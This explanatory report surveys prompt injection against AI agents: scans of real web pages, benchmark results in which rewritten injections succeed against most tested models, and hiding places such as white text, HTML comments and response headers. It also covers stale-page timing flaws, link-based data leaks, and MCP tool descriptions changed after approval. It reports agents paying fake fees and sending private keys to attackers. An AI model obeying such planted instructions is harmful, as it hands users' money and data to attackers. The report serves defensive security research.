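Current models usually ignore the injections that people have found on real pages. Saxton's agents gave the right price by all three routes tested, including one with access to a shell and email. They listed the planted instructions that reached them as untrusted text and did nothing else with them. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports a June 2026 test in which twelve consumer assistants each read a nearly identical page about earbuds. One obeyed the hidden instruction, and three warned the user.

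Each of those tests used only one page design. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had many more to draw on for *BrowseSafe++*, because some of them work for Perplexity, whose browser agent had been reading live websites. They built 32,187 test pages around injections found on real sites between September 2025 and September 2026, and took another 6,488 from an earlier collection. They then gave seven models 1,024 tasks on such pages. If the original injection failed, other AI models studied what the agent had done and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all.

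The table shows, for five of the models, the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last two columns split the results after rewriting by whether the attacker wanted a false answer or a change to something such as a file or message.

| Model | Original injection | After rewriting | False answer | Changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
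| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The 95.4% for Kimi K2 means that at least one of up to 64 wordings worked for nearly every task, not that a typical attempt works 95% of the time. Someone who publishes a page and never learns how agents respond to it is closer to the first column, while someone who can practice privately on the same agent is closer to the second. The test left out some of the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

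Success rates depend heavily on what counts as success. In the table, where a program checked whether the attacker had achieved a goal fixed in advance, Claude Sonnet 5's rate was 2.1%. In a separate test, another model judged whether each agent's response had followed the injection, and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it on at least 19.7% of pages. An agent can start to follow an injection without achieving the attacker's goal, which probably explains much of the gap.

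Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". The rewriting results support that view, since a model that ignores last year's injections may still follow one that someone has tuned against it.

### What scans of the public web have found

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*. Its researchers searched Common Crawl's archive for familiar injection phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection tend to quote these phrases.

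Many of the real hidden instructions were pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners asked for extra context in AI summaries, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A small number of the instructions were meant to steal data or delete the user's files. Google considered the deletion attempt it showed unlikely to work, and it saw little sign of the advanced methods that security researchers had published.

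Google found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 archive than in the one from November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive and also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. In total, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 9,700 of those pages came from Common Crawl, or roughly one in every 124,000 addresses examined there.

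| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots, for example by asking them to include a certain word | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
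| Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 |

Some injections have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Most of the injected text was in the site's own content, and only 1.4% came from visitors' contributions. People also copy from each other, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. This makes today's injections fairly easy to detect, but it doesn't help against someone who writes a new one.

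Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, which they asked to summarize the pages. The closed-source models followed the injected instructions in 5 of 800 runs and the small open models in 50 of 1,200. In six cases a model identified the injection but still followed it, for instance by warning the user about the page and then switching to German as instructed.

Andrews looked only at response headers, the lines a server sends before the page itself. Browsers never display them, but an agent's tools may pass them to the model. In 217,097,223 responses from September 2026, Andrews found headers meant for AI systems from 7,959 sites. Nearly all of these headers were harmless pointers to other resources, such as an llms.txt file. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. A week later, Signals Corps reported scanning llms.txt responses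 from 113,457 sites and finding injection attempts in two.

Khodayari and colleagues found header injections on about 1,640 hosts, over 50 times the 30 that Andrews found. Andrews's sample was less than a fifth the size of theirs, which explains only part of the difference. Khodayari and colleagues also count requests such as "Do not train on this content" as injections, and their machine searches may have found many hosts that a web crawl would miss. One of the header names they found appeared on 1,018 pages across 1,017 hosts, which looks more like a list of machines than a crawl of websites. Andrews's figure is probably the better guide to how often an agent would encounter a header that tries to take it over. The larger figure is probably more useful for judging how widely owners use headers to address AI systems.

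### Payment requests

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes two sites with a more obvious criminal purpose. The first had a page disguised as documentation for a Python package, with hidden text telling AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 license key. The second impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told models to treat it as the official DeBank site.

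Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four paid for the fake key: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake DeBank site under some conditions, but no model did when it also had the official site to compare. Mascellino (2026) reported the findings in *Infosecurity Magazine* on July 6.

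Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the payments made on these real sites were not real. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler suspects it came from earlier scams. The page also showed human visitors the same payment options, so even a real $3 payment wouldn't prove that an agent had made it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes other pages with payment instructions, including one that supplied every detail of a PayPal transaction for agents that could pay.

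### One crawler on one day

A match in Common Crawl is good evidence that an address returned that text to that crawler on that day, but the absence of a match is much weaker evidence that no visitor received it. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, partly because a site could send injections only to particular AI agents and give the crawler a clean page. Some servers already classify their visitors. Andrews found 139 sites with a header reporting whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Google notes that the archive also omits most social media and any site that requires a login or forbids crawling.

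Pages can also change after a scan. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked the 4,608 injections that had been in pages' ordinary HTML elements three months earlier, and the text was gone in 34% of cases. An owner might have removed it, or the server might have recognized an automated browser and withheld it, so the researchers also checked pages by hand in a normal browser window.

Many injections last much longer. Among archived copies from a year before the October 2025 crawl, 66% already contained one. However, Khodayari and colleagues looked only at pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many earlier injections had been removed by then.

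### What a reviewer sees and what the model receives

Saxton planted the instructions using methods found on real pages. Three were invisible text in the body of the page: one in white on a white background, one in a block hidden by the styling code, and one in an element a single pixel wide. The fourth was in an HTML comment (a note in the page's code), and the fifth was in an image's alt text, which describes the picture for people who can't see it. The sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants.

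A text extractor keeps the words in the body of the page and ignores the styling that hides some of them. The three invisible instructions and the visible note therefore all reached Saxton's agents as ordinary sentences. The extractor dropped the comment and the alt text, so the model received four of the six instructions, while a person looking at the page would have seen one.

The difference is in how the page is read, so comparing hashes would not have revealed it. The table extends Saxton's example to response headers and to two other forms in which a tool might pass on a page.

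| Location of the instruction | Person looking at the screen | Saxton's text extractor | Page's HTML code | Full server response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible note | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White, undisplayed or one-pixel text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HTML comment or alt text | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Response header | No | No | No | Yes |

A reviewer who looked at the screen would miss three instructions that the model received. One who searched the page's code would find all six, but might reject a page because of a comment that the model would never receive. Reviewers need the output of the same extractor the model uses to judge what it will read. A software update could change that output even if the page stayed the same.

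Most injections on real sites are in places a reviewer can't see. Khodayari and colleagues classified 87% of the injections they found as invisible to people. About half were in headers, and nearly 2,000 were in structured data, mostly machine-readable page descriptions meant for search engines. The payment scam Zscaler described used one of these to present the license fee as an ordinary product detail.

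The form of the page also affects whether a model obeys. In the summarizing test, models followed 3.9% of injections when they received plain text, 1.1% when they received HTML and 0.2% when they received the full server response. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the code contains clues that the text was hidden, and that converting the page to plain text removes them. But many pages in the longer forms were too big for some of the models, and about a quarter of the runs with full responses ended in an error. Plain text also drops headers and comments, so some injections placed there may never have reached the model. If so, the 3.9% understates how often models obeyed the injections they received.

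### Detectors and their errors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested programs that scan a page for injections before an agent uses it. BrowseSafe++ pairs each attack page with an otherwise identical copy that has no injection, so a detector can't score well just by learning which kinds of site attackers prefer. The researchers trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of these pairs and compared it with general-purpose models on the other 9,175.

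The published accuracy and false-alarm rates imply the shares of attacks caught below, because half of the test pages were attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught, HTML | Clean pages flagged, HTML | Attacks caught, Markdown | Clean pages flagged, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 97% | 21.2% |
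| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | about 77% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 94% | 68.7% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 98% of attacks, but it also flagged two-thirds of the clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard did best overall and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. It had an advantage, though, because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages. Real injections follow so few templates that it may have seen attacks very similar to many of those in the test.

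False alarms would outnumber real detections on the open web. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, a million pages contain about eight. A detector that flags 1.4% of clean pages would raise around 14,000 false alarms while finding those eight. The true ratio could be much better, because the clean test pages came from sites where somebody had planted an injection, and ordinary pages may be easier to judge. Still, the way the benchmark was built also suggests that false alarms are common. Chen, Zhang and colleagues started with over a million pages flagged by Perplexity's classifier or a list of suspicious phrases, and after removing duplicates they confirmed an injection on only 5.3% of them.

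A detector may also give no verdict. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between 25% and 30% of the test pages. Counting each refusal as an alarm raised its false-alarm rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%. Letting those pages through instead would send the model unchecked content.

Detectors also did better on some page formats than on others. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 90% of attacks when it read the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers, but only about 25% when it got a screenshot of the same page. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, caught 74% of attacks in its best text format and 88% when an alarm on any of three formats counted as a detection. Scanning every format would therefore catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

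To compare formats fairly, the researchers kept a test page only if its injection appeared in all four forms, including the screenshot. This rule would have excluded Saxton's white text and HTML comment, as well as most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. The benchmark therefore measures how well a detector recognizes an injection it receives, but not how often an injection reaches the model in a form that the detector never received.

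A separate scan is still useful because a model may recognize an injection when asked to look for one, then obey it while doing something else. Across fifteen models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it had flagged in the detection test. But the scan has to cover what the agent will use. On Saxton's page, a detector given a screenshot could have found only the visible note. If it had cleared the page, its verdict wouldn't have covered the three invisible instructions in the agent's text or anything the council's server sent on a later visit.

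## Agents that act on a page after it has changed

An agent can make a mistake even on an honest page, where a scanner for hidden instructions would find nothing. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a plane ticket if the price is $600 or less. The agent opens the page and finds a price of $500. While the model decides whether to buy, the page refreshes and the price rises to $700, but the agent clicks "Buy" based on the old price.

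In this case the agent makes the check itself, and it acts in the same browser window, so a difference between fetchers can't arise. The mismatch comes entirely from change over time. Agents that operate web pages repeat three steps:

1. The software captures the page as a screenshot, as a text outline of its elements, or as both.
2. The model receives this copy with the user's request and chooses an action, such as a click.
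3. The software performs the action on the live page, then captures the page again.

The page keeps running during the second step, as its scripts load advertisements and its server sends new prices. A person buying a ticket watches the screen until they click, but the model has only the copy from the first step.

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between the screenshot and the action on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu cites a similar range, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, for agents on Android phones.

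### When the same click means something else

Jiang and colleagues define the flaw with two conditions. Write s_c for the state of the page at the check, s_u for its state at the use, and a for the action. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action refers to when the page is in state s. The agent is vulnerable if

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

Suppose the agent plans to click a particular point on the screen. If an advertisement loads at that point while the agent is planning, the click will land on the advertisement, and both conditions hold. If only a clock in the corner changes, the first condition holds but the second doesn't, and the click is safe.

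The plane ticket fits this definition less well, because the "Buy" button is the same whether the ticket costs $500 or $700. The second condition holds only if Bind also covers the price that the agent relied on. A program can easily look up which element a click will hit, but it can't determine from the click that the purchase depended on a price.

### Fourteen cases and ten agents

Jiang and colleagues built nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five cases on real websites. They sorted them into three groups by type of change.

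| Kind of change | Built pages | Real websites |
|---|---|---|
| Layout: elements appear, move or cover each other | Pop-up over a link, rotating advertisement, late-loading advertisement | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon |
| Data: a value changes in place | Ticket price, stock price, items left, auction bid | Apple's share price on Yahoo Finance, Bitcoin's price on CoinMarketCap, a shared Google Sheet |
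| Expiry: a step stops being valid | One-time password, timed test for human visitors | None |

Ten popular open-source agents were tested on all fourteen cases. Every agent failed every data and expiry case. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed all five layout cases, and the other seven agents failed all five. In total, the agents failed 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case.

These results are good evidence that the agents had no protection against such changes. They don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers timed the changes on purpose-built pages to test for the flaw. The ticket page also gave the agent fewer chances to notice the change than most shops would. It raised the price from $500 to $700 and then, after the click, opened a purchase page that didn't display the new price. A real checkout usually shows a total before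 payment.

The real-website cases involved no purchases. In two, the agent only had to report the current price of a share or of Bitcoin, and it failed if the price had changed by the time it answered. Those prices update every few seconds, so an agent that takes ten seconds to reply will usually give an outdated price. Agents could avoid most of the harm by stating the time of the quote.

A hostile site could exploit the same delay. In the threat model that Jiang and colleagues use, the attacker controls only a page that the agent visits. The attack can succeed without injected instructions, even if the model reasons correctly about everything it received.

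### Why selecting an element doesn't protect the price

The seven agents that failed the layout cases click at screen coordinates, much as a person does with a mouse. If an advertisement loads late and pushes the intended button down the page, they click whatever has taken its place. The other three select an element through the page's structure, so their software looks for the "Buy" button wherever it is now. If the button has disappeared, the action normally fails without clicking anything else.

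When a page changes after an agent reads it, how the agent acts matters more than how it reads the page. Midscene, one of the ten agents tested, reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed all fourteen cases.

Selecting the element doesn't protect an agent from a price change. The button still exists and still works, so an agent that finds it will buy the ticket at the new price of $700.

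Agents that select page elements by name can also act on an outdated list of those elements. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tested agents on conflicts between the screenshot and the list of the page's elements. One small model followed the list 11% of the time when it had to answer with coordinates, but 98% of the time when it had to name its target by a text label. A fresh screenshot may therefore be little help to an agent that picks its targets from an outdated list.

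Stale copies can cause failures in ordinary products even without an attacker. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it studied to screen evidence that was nonexistent, stale or tied to the wrong target, so staleness accounts for only part of that figure. Chrome Story (2026) reports that the Gemini agent in Google's Chrome browser failed to fill in some forms because Chrome's parsed copy of the form was out of date. In the fixed version, the agent clicks the first field before filling it in, which prompts Chrome to read the form again.

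### Checking again just before the click

Jiang and colleagues propose a defence called pre-execution validation. When the agent captures the page, the software attaches two monitors that browsers already provide. One records added or removed elements, changed text, and changes to properties such as a link's destination. The other records changes in the size of visible elements. Both run while the model plans. Just before the action, the software checks their records. If both are empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels it and alerts the user. On the ticket page, the new price changes the text, so the software cancels the purchase.

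The researchers added this defense to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all fourteen cases. They ran each case ten times and counted it as failed if any run failed. The share of failed cases fell from 100% to 0%. A written warning to be careful about page updates made no difference, since the model was still planning from an old copy of the page.

The added delay was under 0.05 seconds per action, which is negligible compared with a reasoning step of 5 to 15 seconds. But the final check and the click are still separate operations, so the page can change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between them. If planning takes ten seconds, that window is about 77 times shorter than before.

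Could a hostile page hit that remaining window? Jiang and colleagues first worked out the odds for a simple case, in which planning time is equally likely to take any value in a known range. If the range is 10 to 15 seconds and the page makes one well-timed change, the chance of success is at most

0.13 / (15 − 10) = 2.6%.

In practice the rate was lower. A change at a fixed 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and a change at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded in 3 of 1,000. At these rates the risk to one user is small, but a million agent visits to a site could result in two or three thousand successes.

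The 0% result comes from one agent and the same fourteen cases that illustrate the three kinds of change, so it is weaker evidence about changes outside those cases. The monitors also cover only the page, so they would miss a price increase on the airline's server if the page still showed $500.

Xu tested a similar check for agents that control a whole desktop. Just before the action, the software takes a second screenshot and compares it with the first, both around the click and across the screen, and also compares the lists of open windows. In 180 trials with visible changes, the check stopped every action. In 45 trials where the page changed but looked the same, it stopped one action, and only because of an unrelated animation. These trials assumed an attacker who could already run programs on the user's computer, a much stronger position than owning a website.

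Xu's check would probably miss the ticket's new price as well. Away from the click, it reacts only when more than 0.2% of the screen changes, or about 4,100 pixels on the display Xu describes. Turning a 5 into a 7 in ordinary type changes far fewer pixels. The check is stricter within about 80 pixels of the click, so it might catch the new price there.

### What happens after a stop

A cancelled action counts as a success in the 0% result. That is right for the $700 ticket, which the user didn't want. But when a user has asked for a particular promotion on eBay's rotating banner, cancelling the action leaves the task unfinished. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agent completed with the defence switched on.

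They acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, will also trigger the monitors, but they don't measure how often. A rough calculation suggests that it could be a serious problem. Suppose a page makes a change that the monitors record once a minute on average, at random moments, and that each action takes ten seconds to plan. The chance that one action goes through without a stop is

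e^(−10/60) ≈ 85%.

A task of 20 actions has about a 4% chance of running without a stop. On a page that updates every few seconds, nearly every action would trigger a stop. Xu had no false stops in 30 ordinary runs, but those runs used a clean desktop and were too few to rule out a false-stop rate of several percent.

Chen and Wang (2026) found in *One Step, Four Clocks* that capturing the page again after a stop and having the model start over can make things worse. They built small tasks in which the screen changes while the model plans, with no attacker involved, and compared three policies: keep the original action, restart the model on a newer screenshot, or update only the outdated detail of the pending action, such as the click position. The table gives successes out of 100 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model.

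| Change during planning | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Target drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Target jumps once, then stays put | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Restarting added up to 6.1 seconds, and by then a drifting target had moved again. At the slower drift speed, the original click would have hit the target. Updating the click took about a millisecond, but Chen and Wang had to write a separate update method for each task.

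An update is also the wrong remedy for the ticket, because it would keep the decision to buy, move the click to wherever the "Buy" button now is, and pay $700. In a comparable task from Chen and Wang, a trading signal reversed during planning, and they conclude that such a change requires a new decision. Restarting would work for the ticket if the price stayed at $700 long enough for the model to read it.

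### The check in Chrome

Google builds Chrome on the open-source project Chromium, so anyone can read part of the code for Chrome's agent. In that code, a step named "TimeOfUseValidation" runs immediately before each action (Chromium, 2025). If the validation fails, the browser abandons the action and logs "TOCTOU Check Failed".

According to another Chromium file, the browser checks before an action on a web page that the tab is still open and that the frame (the part of the page that contains the target) still exists. For a click at coordinates, it also checks that the point falls within the page and belongs to the same frame as in the agent's last observation. The developers note in a comment that this frame comparison is impossible without an earlier observation, and they leave open what to do then. A Chromium file list also includes an automated test for pop-ups that appear in the gap.

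These tests address layout changes, but nothing in that file compares prices or other text, so a "Buy" button could pass them even if the price has changed to $700. Google also lists user confirmations for critical steps among Chrome's defences, and CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* reports that completing a purchase requires one. A confirmation protects the buyer if it shows the current price and that price doesn't change before the purchase goes through.

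### Changes between one tool call and the next

Many agents call tools instead of clicking on pages. An agent might read a calendar with one tool and book a meeting with another, and the data can change between the two calls. Lilienthal and Hong studied this version of the problem in August 2025, before the browser study. Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and found only these two studies on TOCTOU flaws. Rashidi traces the flaws in both to the same mistake of checking something once and then trusting it indefinitely.

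Lilienthal and Hong started with 97 tasks from an existing benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office software. They removed prompt injection tasks and tasks that needed only one tool call, which left 66. For each remaining task, they checked whether a later call in the correct sequence assumed that something an earlier call had read was still true. They found 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable. This figure is a judgement about what could go wrong, and some data, such as a calendar that nobody else can edit, may never change in the seconds between two calls.

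The study tested three defences. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, perhaps because the requests were so specific that they left the agent little choice of tools.

The second is an automatic monitor. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and labelled the pairs that could form a risky sequence, and the monitor watched for those pairs. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. Lilienthal and Hong blame the lack of context, since the monitor's labels were based only on the tools and not on the user's request.

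The third defence combines a risky pair of tools into one, so the second call runs right after the first, without waiting for the model. Together, the three defences cut the average window by about 95%, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

The combination also reduced the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which is too small to support a firm conclusion. The 12% is also puzzling, because the researchers had manually judged 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged. A monitor that catches 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would flag about eight, or 12% of 66. If so, the fall to 8% was measured with a monitor that misses most vulnerable plans.

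The shorter window is the more convincing result, but fusing prevents the model from considering the first result before the second call runs. A tool that reads the ticket's price and then buys would buy at any price unless it contains the user's rule, for instance "buy if the price is at most $600". Even with that rule, the price can still change in the 0.08 seconds between the two operations unless the airline's system treats them as one.

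### Testing the condition at the moment of purchase

A rule like that also prevents many of the needless stops. The monitors in the browser study react to any recorded change, but the user of the ticket agent cares about only one number. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared changes that make an agent's action unsafe with changes that are harmless, using sixteen database operations such as restarting a failed job or granting someone access. They had another program change the data just before the agent's action took effect.

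| Guard | Unsafe actions, share of all attempts | Harmless changes that caused a stop | Safe completions, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Stop if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Stop if the record's version number has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Test the action's actual conditions while writing | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The researchers chose the mix of changes and made each one happen between the check and the use, so the percentages can be used to compare the guards but not to predict how often a real system would stop. The last column also counts correct final results that the other program produced.

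Testing the actual conditions works only if someone has listed all of them. Zheng and colleagues tried five more hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and the guard let all five through. A ticket agent that tests only the price would also accept a flight whose departure date had changed.

The software should also keep its own record of what the agent observed. In one variant of the test, the guard relied on a version number that the model had copied into its request. Some models copied it wrongly, and the guard allowed unsafe actions in 4.9% of decisions. When the software recorded the number instead, the guard allowed no unsafe actions.

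The information an agent receives after being stopped also affects whether it retries the unsafe action. When models learned only that the version had changed, and received a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried 48.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when they learned which condition had failed and what the current value was. These were small models, and stronger ones may do better. Still, "The price is now $700, above the $600 limit" is a more useful message than "The page has changed".

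### Browser features that would join the two steps

Web browsers have no general way for an outside program to check a page and act on it in one step. Jiang and colleagues suggest two optional features that would allow this. The first would briefly freeze part of the page, such as the area around a button, so that nothing could change or cover it while the agent acts. The second would let the agent send an action together with a condition, such as the identity and position of the button and a fingerprint of the relevant text. The browser would perform the action only if the condition still held. Otherwise it would return an error explaining the failure, and the agent could look at the page again.

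One developer has already built a form of the freeze. The post *Open-source browser for AI agents* describes a modified version of Chromium that stops a page's scripts and display after every action, then gives the agent a screenshot of the frozen page. However long the model takes to choose its next action, no pop-up will appear where it is about to click.

However, the airline's prices can still change while the page is frozen. If the price on the server rose from $500 to $700, the page would still show $500, and the agent would never receive the refresh that could have revealed the change. One-time passwords would also keep expiring. A condition that the browser tests has the same limit, because the browser can compare only what the page contains.

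To guarantee the price, the agent has to send its price limit to the system that charges the money. Stockbrokers already accept limit orders, which buy a share only at or below a stated price. If the airline accepted an order to buy the ticket for no more than $600, its server could check the price and take the payment in one step, so the agent's ten seconds of planning could no longer lead to a $700 purchase.

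## Approvals that stay with a link or a tool after its content changes

The ticket agent relied on its check for about ten seconds. Other approvals last for months, because software stores them under the name of a link or tool and keeps applying them even if the content changes. Whether this is safe depends on what the approval was for. OpenAI's link check is still safe after such changes, but the tool approvals in the coding tool Cursor were not.

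### Private data inside a web address

Fetching a page sends its address to the website, and websites commonly log these requests, so an address can carry information out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an injected instruction could cause a model to request an address on an attacker's site with private details, such as the user's email address, written into it. The attacker would then find them in the site's log. The user may notice nothing, because the request can happen in the background while the model loads an image or previews a link.

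Letting agents open links only on well-known sites is an incomplete defense, according to OpenAI, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors. A link to a trusted site can therefore lead to an attacker's. A strict list would also block many harmless pages, and frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address. It runs a crawler that finds public pages much as a search engine does, without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens a link on its own, the software checks whether the address is in the crawler's index. If it is, the agent loads it automatically. Otherwise, the software has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

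A match in the index proves that the address was already public. A newspaper article's address, for example, existed independently of the user's chat, so it is unlikely to contain anything private from that chat. An address that a model has just assembled from the user's email almost certainly isn't in the index.

A match doesn't prove that the page is safe or that it is unchanged since the crawler's visit. OpenAI warns that the page may still contain misleading or harmful instructions. But a change to the page doesn't affect the property OpenAI is testing, because the agent requests the same address that the software looked up, and the change adds no private data to that address.

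### Leaks that remain

The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, published on Embrace The Red, he calls the new check a "significant improvement" but not a complete solution.

An agent's choice among public addresses can still leak information. If a hidden instruction makes the agent choose one of 1,000 indexed pages according to a secret number, the site's log reveals up to three digits of that number per visit. Rehberger writes that OpenAI acknowledges this kind of leak in its technical paper. Rehberger suggests caching responses for a few minutes or preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. Either would slow the leak, but some information could still escape.

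The check also protects only the products that use it. OpenAI added an earlier version in December 2023, but Rehberger found ways to bypass it and found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. A developer who doesn't know about the new check could likewise leave it out of another product.

### Tool descriptions that a server can rewrite

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. The agent's software, called the client, requests a list of tools from a server. For each tool, the server returns its name, description and accepted inputs. The model uses this text to choose which tool to call and what to send it, so whoever runs the server can put instructions directly into the model's input.

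Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated an attack with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read a configuration file and a private login key and send them along with the numbers. Cursor's agent did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

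In a second test, a malicious tool's description made the agent send every email to the attacker through a separate, trusted email tool. The attack only required the description to be in the agent's input, so the agent never had to call the malicious tool.

Both descriptions were malicious from the start, so a user who read them in full could have refused the tools. Invariant Labs also warned of a "rug pull", in which a server changes a description after the user has approved the tool. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless description at installation, so reading it carefully would not have helped the user. The server replaced the description after its second use, and the new one led the client to expose messages from a trusted WhatsApp server.

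### One approval for every later command

In Cursor, the command that started a tool server could also change after approval. A project's configuration file gave each MCP server a name and a command to run on the user's computer. Cursor asked for approval the first time it encountered an entry but tied that approval only to the name.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, report in *CVE-2025-54136* that they got approval for a harmless command and then replaced it with one that gave them remote access to the computer. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and did so again each time the user opened the project. According to Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker had to edit the file in a shared code repository or on the user's machine. Most strangers couldn't do that, but a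 malicious colleague or someone using a colleague's stolen account could.

Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. In Check Point's tests of that version, any change to an entry, even one added space, triggered a new prompt, and the changed entry couldn't run until the user approved it.

This is the Unix flaw with a much longer window. The user checked one command, and Cursor later ran another under the same name. OpenAI's link check also stores its result under a name, the link's address, but it checks only whether that address was already public. If a developer treated a match in OpenAI's index as approval of the page's content, that approval would fail for the same reason as Cursor's.

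### What the protocol asks of clients

The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows a server's tool list to change. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients when the list changes. This helps with honest servers, but a dishonest server can change a tool's description without sending a notice.

The specification also forbids a server from varying its list between connections, although the list may depend on the caller's permissions. If a server follows this rule, a security scanner with the agent's permissions gets the same list as the agent at any given moment. But the scanner can't tell whether the server follows the rule for other callers.

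The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explains that tool lists have carried a freshness time since the July 2026 revision. This tells a client how long it can use a stored list before reloading it, and in the specification's example it is 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. It doesn't indicate whether the user has agreed to the new contents. If a tool's description becomes malicious, a client that accepts every change will load it the next time it reloads the list.

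The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, and that clients show the inputs and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. Its security considerations don't include asking for approval again when a tool's definition changes. A proposal to pin tools by digest (a cryptographic hash) was still open on May 1, 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*. The tool definition in the July specification has no digest field.

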